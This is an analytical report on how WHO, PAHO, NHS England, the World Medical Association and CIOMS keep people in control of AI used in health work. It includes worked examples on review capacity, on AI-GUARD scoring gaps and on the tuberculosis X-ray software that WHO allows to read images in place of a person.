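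This is good advice for making a text suit its readers, but it is less clear whether it makes the text true. The radio announcement could meet every specification and still give the wrong advice about fever, in a more convincing tone than the generic version. PAHO's checklist for reviewing prompts has 15 questions on topics such as audience, format, inclusive language and stereotypes, but none is about whether the facts in the output are correct. PAHO says that good prompts reduce later editing but does not measure this. Even if they do, editors may be changing less because the text reads well rather than because it has fewer errors.

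PAHO also describes the benefit in two ways. According to the guide, AI lets staff quickly "initiate" tasks that used to need several rounds of review by communications specialists. PAHO's press announcement says such tasks "can now be completed more efficiently". Finishing tasks sooner, unlike starting them sooner, may mean dropping some rounds of review, and a ministry that reads only the announcement could easily take it as permission to do so.

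Testing a prompt takes more work than it may seem. Suppose a prompt for dengue messages produces a serious error in one out of 20 outputs. A team that tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no error (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the team needs 59 outputs, and checking them at three minutes each takes about three hours. That time is well spent if health workers will use the prompt 1,000 times, because at that rate it would produce around 50 serious errors. Sharing the prompt lets more teams benefit from the same testing, but it also passes any flaw the tests missed to every ministry that copies it.

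The test results can also go out of date, because the same prompt may produce different results after the supplier updates the model. A prompt library should therefore record which model the team tested, and someone should repeat the tests after an update.

### Use that staff do not disclose

Review rules work only if the reviewer knows that AI was used. WHO does not appear to have published figures on how many staff follow the note. The nearest evidence is a survey of 2,539 humanitarian workers in 144 countries, cited by The Geneva Learning Foundation. Of those surveyed, 70% used AI daily or weekly, but only 22% said that their organisation had a formal AI policy. People who use AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it, and WHO, unlike most of these employers, has both a policy and approved tools. The figures are therefore not an estimate for WHO, but they suggest that hidden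 use there is probably more than negligible.

Khuloud Odeh, chief information officer at ITU, another UN agency, also thinks that AI use is hard to control and that employees will probably experiment even without institutional support (Smith, 2026, *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*). Some UN agencies offer "sandboxes", closed environments where staff can try tools safely. Unlike a ban, these give staff a reason to be open about their experiments.

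Hossain argues that WHO has been slow to use AI internally, citing its current restructuring procedure, which relies on spreadsheets and organisation charts that staff draw by hand. But WHO describes Copilot as "embedded in daily work". Both accounts may be right, because employees can use AI all day for their own drafts while the official procedures stay the same. In that case, the procedures will not show where AI shaped a document.

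Approved tools reduce the danger of leaks but do little to make people admit that they used AI. The Geneva Learning Foundation describes a "transparency trap", in which health workers who disclose AI use risk having their work dismissed as inauthentic, while those who conceal it carry the ethical burden alone. Concealment also weakens review. A manager who thinks an experienced colleague wrote a briefing note will read it for its argument and will probably not look up each reference. With a label such as "AI-assisted", she would know that AI was used but not what still needed checking. A statement that the author had compared every figure with its source would be more useful to her and less embarrassing for the author to write.

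### Agents and the gap in the rules

WHO staff with a full Copilot licence can now build their own agents to automate business processes, and WHO's internal catalogue, the AI Marketplace, lists agents as well as applications. In February 2026, WHO (2026) pointed staff to a Microsoft course on getting started with agents. However, the list of permitted uses has no entry for agents, and WHO does not appear to have issued a separate policy on them.

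An employee could assemble an agent entirely from permitted uses. Suppose it transcribes a meeting, summarises it, drafts emails about the agreed actions and puts the deadlines in people's calendars. A participant from a health ministry says "we can't commit to June", but the agent transcribes this as "we can commit to June". It then lists June as agreed in the summary, and prepares an email thanking the ministry for its commitment and a calendar invitation. If the employee has to approve only the email and the invitation, both will look fine because they match the summary. She is much more likely to catch the mistake if the agent has to stop after the summary, while she still remembers the meeting and before it has written to anyone.

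## AI assists and people decide: guidance for clinical care and health policy

WHO gives hospitals and ministries much the same advice as it gives its own staff, but a mistake in a clinic can injure a patient who never chose the tool. The main text is its 2021 ethics guidance. *Global health and big data* (Goodman, Litewka, Malpani and colleagues, 2023) traces WHO's work on the subject to a meeting on the ethics of AI and large health data sets, which the University of Miami hosted in 2017.

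### Six principles, with autonomy first

Under the 2021 guidance, AI for health should protect human autonomy, promote well-being and safety, be transparent and explainable, have clearly assigned responsibility, serve everyone fairly, and be responsive and sustainable. ITU (2022) endorsed the same six principles in a non-binding publication.

WHO summarizes the first principle as "Humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". It adds that health workers should have the information they need to use AI safely, that patients should understand what part AI plays in their care, and that valid consent should protect patients' data. The principle therefore covers both the doctor's control and the patient's choice. These usually agree, but giving the doctor the final say does not add to the autonomy of a patient who trusts the software more than a tired doctor.

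The principle on responsibility is looser. WHO asks for points of human supervision "upstream and downstream of the algorithm", and for a way to question decisions and obtain redress. A hospital could provide that supervision by testing software before use and auditing it afterwards, without anyone reviewing each result. WHO's recommendation on tuberculosis, which allows software to read chest X-rays in place of a person, fits this looser reading better than the strict one.

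WHO asked the campaign group Privacy International to review the guidance. In *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, the group called it thorough but wanted WHO to do more to challenge the assumption that AI will necessarily bring benefits. The criticism is fair, because a principle about who controls a tool matters only after someone has decided to buy it.

### Why a person should decide

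Suppose a woman with high blood pressure visits a rural clinic, and software recommends a drug that requires regular blood tests. The nearest laboratory is a day's journey away.

A patient can consent to treatment only if someone explains what the drug does and what part the software played in choosing it. The software may also lack information about the local laboratory. WHO calls this problem contextual bias, in which a model's built-in assumptions about where people will use it lead to advice that suits a different setting. For example, a health ministry in a poor country that asks for a summary of how to treat a disease may receive an approach that works only in a rich country.

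If the drug harms her, she also needs someone who must answer for the decision. A doctor has a duty to put her interests first and faces sanctions for neglecting it. Software developers have no such duty to patients, according to WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), and those at companies ultimately work in the company's interest. The last argument concerns trust. The World Medical Association, the world body of national medical associations, argues in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) that people must be able to question and override AI, because otherwise clinicians may reject valuable tools or rely too heavily on opaque ones.

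Not all of these arguments require a doctor to make the decision. Consent requires that the patient knows about the software and can refuse it. The argument from context becomes weaker if the clinic tells the software that it has no laboratory, although somebody has to notice that the software lacks this information. A hospital could answer for the harm instead of an individual doctor. Whether people trust a human decision more is an empirical question, and the answer could change. The arguments make a strong case for having someone who can explain, correct and answer for what the software does, and a weaker one for having someone approve every output.

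### Language models in the clinic

WHO's 2024 guidance covers large multi-modal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. WHO lists automation bias among their main risks in clinical care. False statements from these models look just like true ones, and for some diagnoses, no test can confirm the answer.

WHO cites a study in which language models invented material 3% to 27% of the time when summarising simple sets of facts. Newer models probably do better, but a lower error rate makes it harder to stay alert. At a rate of 3%, a doctor who reads 100 summaries a week will encounter about three errors in that time. At 0.3%, she will encounter one about every three weeks, after more than 300 summaries without an error.

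In 2024, WHO had mixed evidence on how useful AI was. In US pilot projects, a model drafted doctors' replies to patients' messages, and the drafts needed heavy editing. But when evaluators compared a chatbot's answers with doctors' answers to 195 questions from an online forum, they preferred the chatbot's in nearly 80% of cases. That suggests the chatbot wrote answers people liked, but not necessarily safe ones.

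WHO also warns that clinicians who hand routine duties to computers may lose the skill to overrule an algorithm confidently, or to carry out a procedure when the network fails. It describes this as a long-term risk, not an observed effect. A related worry is "moral de-skilling", in which doctors who consult a chatbot about ethical dilemmas become unable to make hard judgements themselves. Chatbots can give very inconsistent moral advice, but in experiments their advice influenced people's moral judgement even when people knew it came from a chatbot. A disclaimer that advice comes from a chatbot is therefore unlikely to protect users enough.

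WHO points out that if clinicians lose the skills to provide care without AI, patients may be unable to withhold consent to its use. A hospital that wants to offer patients a real choice has to keep some staff in practice at working without AI, and WHO does not estimate what that would cost.

### The physician in the loop

The World Medical Association is stricter than WHO about who must be in control. Under its "physician-in-the-loop" rule, a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs before they shape clinical care and must keep final authority over them. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in keeping them in control. It says it prefers the term "augmented intelligence" partly because the term helps doctors make their case to regulators and policy-makers. The rule may still be right, but this interest is a reason to examine how it would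 work where doctors are scarce.

Suppose one physician supervises 12 nurses, each of whom sees 25 patients a day with the help of diagnostic software. Reviewing all 300 outputs at two minutes each would take the physician ten hours a day and leave no time for patients. She could skim the outputs, or the nurses could work without the software. The association wants AI to serve places with few resources but does not explain how its rule would work there. WHO's principle requires only that people stay in control, which a well-trained nurse could do.

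The association also accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, as long as a human remains accountable, but it does not name the tasks. This is hard to reconcile with having a physician review all outputs, unless the association means only tasks that do not affect care, such as scheduling.

It places final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment on the physician in every case, but also asks that developers, doctors and healthcare organisations share legal liability according to their roles. These positions are compatible if a doctor answers to her profession and a developer pays part of the damages. In practice, though, a complaint is likely to be made first against the person named on the record.

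In its statement, the association asks healthcare organisations to provide simulation exercises, periodic practice and written procedures for when AI fails, so that clinicians can still perform essential tasks without it. It doesn't specify how often clinicians should practise.

Under the statement, patients should be able to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment "where feasible". Where AI is too deeply built into the system for that, the association wants patients' data to be anonymous and untraceable. This protects their privacy but doesn't help those who object to being assessed by a machine. The association does not give patients an equivalent right to ask for the machine's assessment without the doctor's.

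### Who checks an AI-written note in England

International bodies leave most of the detail to national authorities, and many countries have started using AI tools before making a plan. WHO's European office reported in November 2025 that 32 of 50 countries used AI-assisted diagnosis, but only four had a national strategy for AI in health.

England has detailed rules for at least one tool, the ambient scribe, which records a consultation, transcribes it and turns the transcript into notes or letters. Some products also assign clinical codes and suggest referrals, which makes them a small chain of AI tools. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* sets out the rules for clinicians, and its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* sets out those for hospitals and practices. The two documents divide the checking as follows.

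| Who | What they check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Every note or letter, for accuracy | Before it enters the patient's record |
| Someone who knows the language | A translated consultation, where it needs an extra check | Before it enters the record |
| Hospital or practice | Clinical risks, data protection and the product's regulatory status | Before adoption |
| Hospital or practice | Accuracy in use, including for patients with different accents, with data that the manufacturer did not collect or analyse | Throughout use |
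| Supplier | The product's performance on the market | Throughout use |
| NHS England | Whether the supplier's evidence for the national registry is complete | At registration |

The clinician is well placed to check the AI scribe's note because she was in the room, and she is clearly responsible for its accuracy. But she may check it too late. NHS England tells clinicians to check each note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review" but sets no limit. A doctor who checks 20 notes at the end of the day will have forgotten much of what the first patients told her. Omissions are harder to catch than mistakes. If a patient mentioned in passing that she had stopped taking her tablets and the scribe left it out, the note would still read as complete.

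NHS England also suggests wording for telling patients about the scribe, including a statement that the clinic deletes the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. Deleting the recording is good for privacy, but it makes later checks much weaker because an auditor could only judge whether a note was plausible, not compare it with the conversation. Hospitals can adapt the wording, and one that wanted to measure accuracy could keep a random sample of recordings for a few weeks with the patients' agreement.

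The suppliers' registry offers less assurance than it may appear to, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It does not endorse any of them. Each hospital still has to examine the evidence and may also be liable for claims, although a clear contract can pass some of the cost to the supplier.

Clinicians must tell patients about the AI scribe at the start of a session but don't need their explicit consent. If a patient objects, the clinician should explain how going without the scribe could affect her care, for example by leaving less time for her, and then respect her decision. This explanation is honest, but a patient who has waited two months for a ten-minute appointment may not feel very free to refuse.

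NHS England is more careful about AI translation than WHO is for its own staff, who may send internal emails translated only by AI if they add a disclaimer. The difference makes sense because a translation error in a patient's record, such as a wrong dose, can do more harm than one in an internal email.

### Evidence and values in health policy

In a health ministry, the person who reads an AI summary may be several steps away from the people the decision affects. For this setting, WHO recommends "augmentation over automation" in its 2026 discussion paper on AI and evidence-informed policy. AI can search for studies, combine data and simulate policies, but officials should treat its findings as provisional inputs. They remain responsible for framing the question, judging the quality of the evidence, interpreting it in context and weighing the ethics. Tasks that require value judgements or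 work with the people affected should stay with humans.

Value judgements are hard to keep separate, however, because some of them are built into what the software calculates. Suppose a ministry has ten vaccination teams, and each would prevent 40 cases of measles in the capital or 25 in a remote province. Software that minimises cases would recommend sending all ten to the capital, which would prevent 400 cases. Sending four to the province would prevent 340. WHO wants people to decide questions such as whether reaching the province is worth 60 more cases. But if the software presents only the plan with the fewest cases, the minister will not know there was a choice, and whoever told the software to minimise cases will already have made it, perhaps without noticing.

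WHO warns that AI may favour goals that are easy to measure over others such as social cohesion, and that it may overlook fairness when it compares policies. Asking the software for several plans based on different objectives would help the minister see the trade-offs of each choice.

To keep people in control, WHO recommends "human-in-the-loop decision gateways", along with bias tests, audits and trials in a controlled setting. It does not define a gateway, but the term presumably means a point where a person must approve the work before it proceeds. WHO also offers no test of whether a gateway works. The approval rate alone would not show this, because if officials approve 98 of every 100 AI-drafted briefs, the briefs may be excellent or the officials may not be reading them.

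A ministry could measure how many serious errors its officials catch by planting some. It might send 20 briefs through the gateway, each with one serious mistake, and remove any that the officials missed before they reached the minister. Suppose the officials stopped 12. The gateway would then let through 40% of serious errors, and if 5% of ordinary briefs contained one, 2% of all briefs would reach the minister with a serious error. Because 20 is a small sample, the true share that officials stop could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The ministry should also count how many sound briefs the officials sent back, because officials who rejected every brief would catch every planted error.

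Even after a good result, the ministry would need to repeat the test regularly, because the abilities a gateway depends on may decline. WHO warns that over-reliance on AI may weaken policy-makers' critical analysis and independent judgement, and with them an institution's ability to challenge what AI produces.

The paper is a basis for discussion. WHO acknowledges that the broader usefulness of AI in this kind of policy work remains uncertain, and that research on AI for health policy lags behind research on AI for clinical tasks.

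### Ethics committees and their own use of AI

An independent research ethics committee usually has to approve a medical study on human participants before it begins. In its 2026 report on AI-related research, WHO describes committees struggling to do this job. They often review a study before its risks are visible. Many members are volunteers who have too many studies to read and may lack expertise in AI, so review can become a "box-ticking exercise". Companies may not submit their research at all, and studies of anonymous public data are often exempt. Meanwhile, an AI product can reach the market within 12 months of the research behind it.

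WHO wants to give the committees more members and training, but it also wants to share their work with others because it fears that a wider mandate would overwhelm them. Researchers would look for errors and risks during development, funders would require ethics training, and data access committees would review requests for health data. Journals and regulators would check later stages. This is more realistic than expecting one committee to foresee everything, but it creates a risk that each body will assume another has already checked. WHO wants every party to have a distinct role, and how well this works will depend largely on whether countries write those roles down.

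Committees can use AI as well, and WHO thinks it likely that some members already use ordinary chatbots. A model could check that an application is complete, find relevant precedents and make decisions more consistent between committees. WHO cites a study by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, who tested four language models not designed for ethics review. With suitable prompts, the models gave appropriate information about informed consent. They did less well at judging whether a placebo group was suitable and at identifying risks to participants, which are among a committee's most important tasks.

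WHO worries that members of ethics review committees will defer to a model instead of using their own judgement, especially in low- and middle-income countries, where training in ethics review is limited. It wants committees in those countries to build up their members' skills before they use AI. This is sensible but hard on them, because committees with few trained staff also have the most to gain from a tool that saves time.

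Researchers can use the same models to prepare their applications. That may improve a weak protocol, but WHO notes that it could also help researchers avoid phrases that a committee's model would flag. Suppose a company plans to test a malaria drug on children and give the control group a placebo, although an effective treatment exists. The company's model describes what the control group receives as "supportive care". The committee's model flags nothing, so the members receive a summary with no concerns. WHO insists that AI should not replace discussion among members and with researchers. In this case, a member would uncover the problem by asking the company what the children in the control group would be given for their malaria.

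## Human control scaled to the stakes

Ethics committee members, like many people who review AI outputs, have more to read than they can read well. One response is to check outputs more closely when a mistake could do more harm, because a reviewer who checks everything equally gives most of her time to the most common kind of output. Suppose she has four hours for 100 outputs, of which 95 are internal emails and five are draft outbreak alerts. If she divides her time equally, each alert gets 2.4 minutes, but if she limits each email to one minute, she has 29 minutes for each alert. She will miss a few more mistakes in the emails, but most of them will do little harm.

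Scaling human control to the stakes works only if somebody can tell in advance which outputs matter. Even an email may contain a wrong dose, and a manager who wants a tool approved quickly has a reason to call it harmless. An institution therefore needs rules for judging the stakes. AI-GUARD, which PAHO published in 2026 with the Inter-American Development Bank, is a detailed attempt at such rules. It is advisory and does not replace a country's own legal, ethical or procurement review.

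### From a five-minute scan to a tier

An assessment begins with a seven-question scan that should take about five minutes. The questions cover the problem, the reason for using AI, the type of project, its influence on decisions, the people it affects, the evidence that it works, and who is in charge. Each answer scores from 1 to 4. The assessor averages three of the answers to score strategic value, two to score risk exposure, and two to score readiness. An average below 2 counts as low, and 3 or above counts as high.

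The names of the scores can mislead, because a high score means that a project needs more attention, not that it is good. For example, a team that builds its own model with no defined objective and no clear reason to prefer AI gets 4 for each of the first three answers, so its "strategic value" is rated high. The scoring still errs on the side of caution, because two high scores put a project in the top tier.

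Projects with mostly low scores go into tier 1, and those with two or more moderate scores go into tier 2. Some features put a project in tier 3 whatever its averages, such as influence on diagnosis, eligibility or public resources; national scale; effects on vulnerable people; and automation that largely replaces human decisions. PAHO wants assessors to choose the higher tier when in doubt.

| | Tier 1: everyday use | Tier 2: programmes | Tier 3: high impact |
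|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Drafting, translation, transcription | Triage support, surveillance dashboards | National outbreak detection, diagnosis |
| Checklist | 18 items, 5–7 minutes | 25 items, 15–20 minutes | 29 items, 25–35 minutes |
| Minimum public health value | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Minimum readiness | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Minimum bias score | None | 60 | 70 |
| Assessment expires after | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

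At tier 3, people outside the project must carry out the assessment and declare any conflicts of interest. But a project leader who would prefer tier 2 can complete the scan alone, and nobody else has to check the answers that determine the tier.

The assessment grows from tier to tier, but the review of individual outputs hardly changes, because even at tier 1 PAHO tells institutions that a person must always review what the AI generates. An institution that followed this literally would save time on paperwork but not on checking. The reviewer with 95 emails would still have to decide for herself how closely to read them.

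### Scores, minimums and automatic failures

After the scan, the assessor completes a checklist with four "pillars": governance and accountability, use and human control, safeguards against risk and bias, and readiness for deployment. Each "yes" earns two points, each "partial" one point and each "no" zero, and each pillar's total becomes a percentage. The evidence score comes from the answers on deployment. Overall readiness is the average of the governance, human control and evidence scores.

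Public health value and bias have separate scores. Value depends partly on whether the project has a clear problem to solve and measurable outcomes. A higher bias score means better safeguards, even though it is called the "Bias & Equity Risk Index".

A project can proceed if it reaches every minimum for its tier and, at tier 1, also gets 80% of all the points on the checklist. A project with gaps it can close gets a conditional authorisation, under which a named person must deal with each gap within 90 days at tier 2 or 60 days at tier 3. Anything worse must go back for redesign.

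A project must be redesigned, whatever its scores, if it fails any of five rules. At tiers 2 and 3, it fails if it has no working, documented override or no senior owner. At tier 3, it also fails if nobody has tested how well it works for different population groups, or if it lacks independent validation or a plan for continuous monitoring. PAHO is not entirely consistent about validation, since the tier 3 checklist only "strongly" recommends the external validation that the failure rule requires.

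Tier 3 systems must have a human in the loop, so a person approves each decision. An institution may let the system act by default, or without anyone watching, only if it justifies and documents the exception and obtains approval after a legal and ethical review. In every case, a designated authority must be able to switch the system off.

Assessments can also lapse before their expiry date, because at tier 3 any update to the underlying model requires a new one. For a system built on a supplier's language model, that could mean several reassessments a year. The estimate of 35 minutes for the forms' 29 items allows just over a minute for each, so it presumably excludes the time needed to gather the evidence.

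### An outbreak-detection system that fails

PAHO gives the example of a health ministry that wants a system to detect outbreaks nationwide from health records, laboratory reports and symptom data. The system would influence where emergency resources go, so it belongs in tier 3. Its public health value is 76, above the minimum of 70.

The ministry has named a senior owner but has no oversight committee, and its audit clauses and incident reporting are only partly in place. That earns 4 of 8 points for governance, or 50. It has partly defined human oversight, but it neither logs overrides nor trains users formally, which earns 1 of 6 points for human control, or 16.7. It has draft documentation and part of a monitoring plan, but no independent validation and no way of detecting whether the model is getting worse as the data change. That earns 2 of 8 points for evidence, or 25. Readiness is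 therefore:

(50 + 16.7 + 25) / 3 = 30.6

The minimum is 70. The bias score has the same minimum but is only 25. The project breaks at least two of the automatic-failure rules because it has neither independent validation nor tests on population groups, and it probably also breaks the rule on overrides. The recommendation is to redesign it.

The example covers only 11 of the 22 items that count towards readiness. Even with full marks for the other 11, the ministry would reach only 65.5, so leaving them out does not change the result.

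Value and readiness each have a minimum score, so the system's high value could not make up for its poor readiness. But good scores for governance and evidence can make up for a very low score for human control, which has no minimum.

### Passing with almost no human control

Suppose a regional health authority has a dashboard that emails district teams whenever its dengue forecast passes a threshold. The authority puts it in tier 2, where PAHO lists surveillance dashboards. The checklist has five items on human control at this tier: review before action, an override, a log of overrides, training for users, and a clear line between the AI's recommendation and the final decision. The dashboard has only the override, because an officer can retract a warning after it has gone out. It gets 2 of 10 points, or 20. If its scores for governance and evidence are perfect, its readiness is:

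(100 + 20 + 100) / 3 = 73.3

This clears the minimum of 65 even though nobody reviews a warning before it goes out. The other two scores need to average only 87.5 to reach that minimum. Full marks for evidence also require answering "yes" to whether human oversight can be staffed sustainably, which is easy when nobody has to review anything.

The authority still needs at least 60 for public health value and 60 for bias, but neither score depends on human control. The automatic-failure rules don't stop the dashboard either. It has an override, and the authority can satisfy the ownership rule by naming a senior official. The other three rules are binding only at tier 3. Without the override rule, a tier 2 system with no human control could score 66.7 for readiness and pass.

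Oddly, tier 1 is stricter in this respect. An office writing assistant that met only one of its five human-control items, but got full marks for everything else, would score 28 of 36 points (77.8%). This is below the required 80%, so it would get only a conditional authorisation.

The written requirements close part of the gap. An assessor could argue that a dashboard that sends warnings by itself automates a decision, or that it allocates public resources if spraying crews follow its warnings. Either argument would put the dashboard in tier 3, where review is mandatory unless the authority obtains an exception. But another assessor could reply that the district teams still decide what to do. The tier depends on how someone describes the system during the opening scan, which comes before the checklist question about review. Answering "no" to that question lowers the score by two points but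 does not lead to the tier being reconsidered.

The scoring is just as lenient at tier 3. A system with only an override earns 16.7 for human control, the same as the failing outbreak system, and full marks for governance and evidence would raise its readiness to 72.2. Because the score doesn't provide protection at this tier, the mandatory requirements for review and an off switch have to.

The director who signs the approval may not notice the problem, because the summary form lists value, governance, bias, evidence and overall readiness but omits human control. For the dengue dashboard, she would see 100 for governance, 100 for evidence and 73.3 for readiness, and would have to calculate the human control score of 20 herself.

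Adding the score to the form would be easy. Setting a minimum of 60, like the one for bias, would not ensure review before action, because the dashboard could reach 60 with just an override, a log and trained users. A better rule for tier 2 would require the institution to justify the lack of review and get it approved, as it must at tier 3. Skipping review may be justified for a chatbot that has to answer the public immediately. Even then, an override protects people only if someone uses it, which a checklist completed before deployment cannot establish.

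### Less review as evidence grows

Drug-safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, offers a more flexible model. Companies and regulators collect reports of suspected side effects and look for patterns in them. In 2022 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which develops guidelines on drug safety, convened a group from regulators, industry and universities to agree on principles for using AI. The group warned on its web page, *Working Group XIV*, that automation aimed only at efficiency could eliminate the value that people in the loop add. Its final report, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), sets no scores or pass marks.

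CIOMS recommends that people review a high share of outputs at first and a lower share as the system proves reliable. If performance drops, the organisation should increase review again, to every output if necessary. For example, if software fails to recognise some serious side effects, staff could review every report it classed as non-serious until they understand the fault. This is more precise than a tier because it directs reviewers to the outputs likely to contain a known error.

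CIOMS does not specify how much evidence would justify less review. The amount needed depends partly on how many outputs a tool produces. If reviewers check 300 outputs and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a tool that produces 20 outputs a day would make one serious error every five days, while one that produces 8,000 would make 80 a day. To be equally confident that the larger system makes no more than one serious error a day, reviewers would need to check about 24,000 outputs without finding one, which would take 400 hours at a minute each. They might also miss some errors, because rare ones are easy to overlook.

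Rating the risk is also circular. One method that CIOMS describes, proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration, combines the harm a wrong decision could do with how far the decision relies on the model. A human reviewer reduces that reliance and so lowers the rating, but the rating also helps determine how much human review the system needs. If the reviewer approves everything without reading it, the organisation has lowered the rating without lowering the risk. AI-GUARD's opening scan has a similar weakness, because a system scores only 2 out of 4 for influence if it "supports" decisions that people make.

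To track all this, CIOMS offers a grid of seven principles and five stages in a system's life, from the first specification to routine use. In each cell, an organisation records what it has done or where the documents are. The grid does not average its entries, so a low entry for human oversight stays visible, whereas averaging can hide it in AI-GUARD. But no entry stops a project automatically, so the grid depends on a governance body that is willing to stop one.

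### When volume decides instead of the stakes

In practice, the number of outputs can determine how much people review, whatever the stakes. In one CIOMS case study, a drug company and its contractor used AI to translate side-effect reports into English, and human translators checked every translation. Translating from Portuguese still took about 30% less work. In another, staff checked all the data that a language model had extracted from case reports, correcting an average of 2.4 out of 69 data points. The company estimated that the tool still saved 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case. The trial involved only four professionals, but it suggests that full review is sometimes feasible.

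Fewer than 10% of the AI translations now need correcting, and the company is considering checking only a sample. Whether that is wise depends on the kind of mistakes the translators correct. If 80 of 1,000 translations contain a mistake, a 10% sample will catch about eight and let about 72 through. That is acceptable for clumsy wording but not for wrong doses, and the case study does not distinguish between the two.

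A regulator in a third case study receives about 8,000 side-effect reports a day. Software looks for duplicates so that the regulator can leave them out of its statistics. Staff can correct the software's results when they study a particular group of cases, but they can't review its daily output. At one minute per report, that would take about 17 people working full time.

According to CIOMS, a duplicate that the software misses has little or no effect on patient safety. Wrongly removing a genuine report could matter more, because it makes the link between a drug and a side effect look weaker. If the software flagged 10% of reports as duplicates and 5% of those flags were wrong (the error rate in one early test), the statistics would lose 40 genuine reports a day. Losing one of only three reports of a rare reaction could delay its discovery.

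AI-GUARD would probably call for review the other way round. Translation is one of its examples for tier 1, while software that removes reports from a national database would belong in tier 3 and need an approved exception to run without review. CIOMS similarly requires a risk assessment to justify having no person involved. Yet the case study acknowledges that the regulator has not fully assessed the risks to its statistics and has no solid plan for quality assurance. The software may well be good enough, since it outperformed the regulator's existing methods. But the regulator has no human review because there are too many reports, and it has not yet shown that this is safe.

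### A register for tools that share a reviewer

Several tools can also exceed a reviewer's capacity together, even if none would alone. CIOMS calls the monitoring of several AI models "human on many loops", but does not say how many one person can handle. Under AI-GUARD, assessors score each project separately. At tiers 2 and 3, they must say whether human oversight is sustainably staffed, but only for that project. At tier 2, a "no" lowers overall readiness by only about four points.

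PAHO (2024) announced another toolkit from the bank and PAHO, this one for assessing whole countries and institutions. According to PAHO, it helps identify the skills and capacities needed to oversee AI. But knowing that an office has a trained epidemiologist doesn't tell us how many of her hours its AI tools already take up.

A register could add up those hours. Suppose that a regional office has approved five tools, and that one epidemiologist on duty has six hours a day to check their output:

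| Tool | Tier on its own | Feeds into | Daily checking | Daily work without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert drafting | 3 | Ministries' decisions | 12 × 10 min = 120 min | 6 hours |
| Signal ranking | 2 | Alert drafting | 60 × 1.5 min = 90 min | 5 hours |
| Translation | 1 | Signal ranking, alert drafting | 30 × 3 min = 90 min | 15 hours |
| Report summaries | 1 | Alert drafting | 20 × 4 min = 80 min | 5 hours |
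| Replies to ministries | 1 | No other tool | 10 × 7 min = 70 min | 3 hours |
| Total | | | 450 min | 34 hours |

No tool needs more than a third of her time, so five assessors could each truthfully say that the staffing is sustainable. But together the checks take seven and a half hours, so she will have to skip some or do them all about 20% faster than planned.

During an outbreak, several tools need more checking at once. If the numbers of alerts, signals and translations double, the checks take 12.5 hours, which is too much for two epidemiologists. The register should therefore include figures for a busy day as well as a normal one.

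It should also record which tools depend on which. On its own, the translation tool belongs in tier 1, but a mistranslated symptom can determine whether an alert goes out. A sensible rule would be to give each tool the highest tier of any tool that relies on it. In this office, translation, summaries and signal ranking would move up to tier 3. The same translation software could stay in tier 1 where staff use it only for a newsletter.

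Moving tools up a tier adds work, but the office can also use the register to find ways to save some. If the 12 alerts are based on reports that the office has also translated and summarised, the epidemiologist could open each original once and check the translation, summary and alert against it. That would save up to 84 minutes and bring the total close to six hours. The check would probably be better too, because she would compare the alert with its source instead of with another tool's output.

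The last column of the table matters if the office has to switch off its tools. PAHO requires a plan for returning to manual work whenever an institution suspends a system in an emergency. If all five tools run on the same language model and that model fails, the office will face 34 hours of manual work a day. Five separate plans might all rely on the same two colleagues. With a register, the office could see this beforehand and decide which work to drop.

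The person who keeps the register needs the authority to refuse a new tool if its reviewers would have no time to check it. She should use system records, where possible, to measure how long checks take, because people who want a tool approved may underestimate the time. If a check planned for ten minutes usually takes 40 seconds, she should find out why before she approves another tool.

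## The case for letting machines take over whole tasks

If a reviewer regularly spends 40 seconds on a check that should take ten minutes, her institution can give her more time or ask whether it needs the check. Some people think that when a machine does a well-defined task as well as the people available to do it, or when nobody is available, insisting on a person wastes money and sometimes lives. They compare the machine with the nurse or general practitioner who would otherwise do the work, not with the best specialist in the capital.

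Suppose a mobile clinic X-rays 200 people a day for tuberculosis in a district without a radiologist, and a radiologist in the capital can read 50 of the images a day. After 20 working days, 3,000 images are waiting. The last person in the queue will wait about three more months for a result and may infect others in the meantime. Software can read each image before the patient leaves.

WHO accepts this reasoning for tuberculosis X-rays. K. Rifat Hossain, the former WHO official, applies something similar to WHO's own documents.

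### X-rays that no person reads

In 2021 WHO recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers screening, which looks for the disease in people who may feel well, and triage, which sorts patients who have come to a clinic. It is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO (2025) kept it unchanged in a guideline on tuberculosis and other conditions.

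WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports evidence from three independent evaluations of three products. The evaluators set each product to catch 90% of confirmed cases, noted how many healthy people it wrongly flagged, and compared it with human readers of the same images. Results for both people and software varied so much between places that WHO's expert panel could not combine them into one figure. But the ranges for software and human readers overlapped heavily, and the panel saw "little difference" between them. The panel also noted that general practitioners without training in radiology often read these X-rays, so a comparison with skilled readers probably understates what the software would add.

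Not every product is good enough. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, only six of the 12 matched an expert reader. WHO therefore judges each product individually, using independent test results. In June 2025 it approved six products for screening, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a bulletin from the European HIV patients' group EATG.

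The draft technical requirements that WHO (2024) circulated for comment cover only software that replaces the human reader, not software that assists one. A manufacturer therefore can't make up for weak software by promising that a doctor will check the result.

The software takes over one decision, whom to send for a sputum test, and people still do most of the surrounding work. A radiographer takes the X-ray and checks that it is usable, the tuberculosis programme sets the score above which someone needs a further test, a laboratory tests the sputum, and a clinician treats those who test positive. Radiologists are still needed to tell different lung diseases apart and to read children's X-rays, according to WHO's *Tuberculosis*.

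### What a second reader would have cost in Yichang

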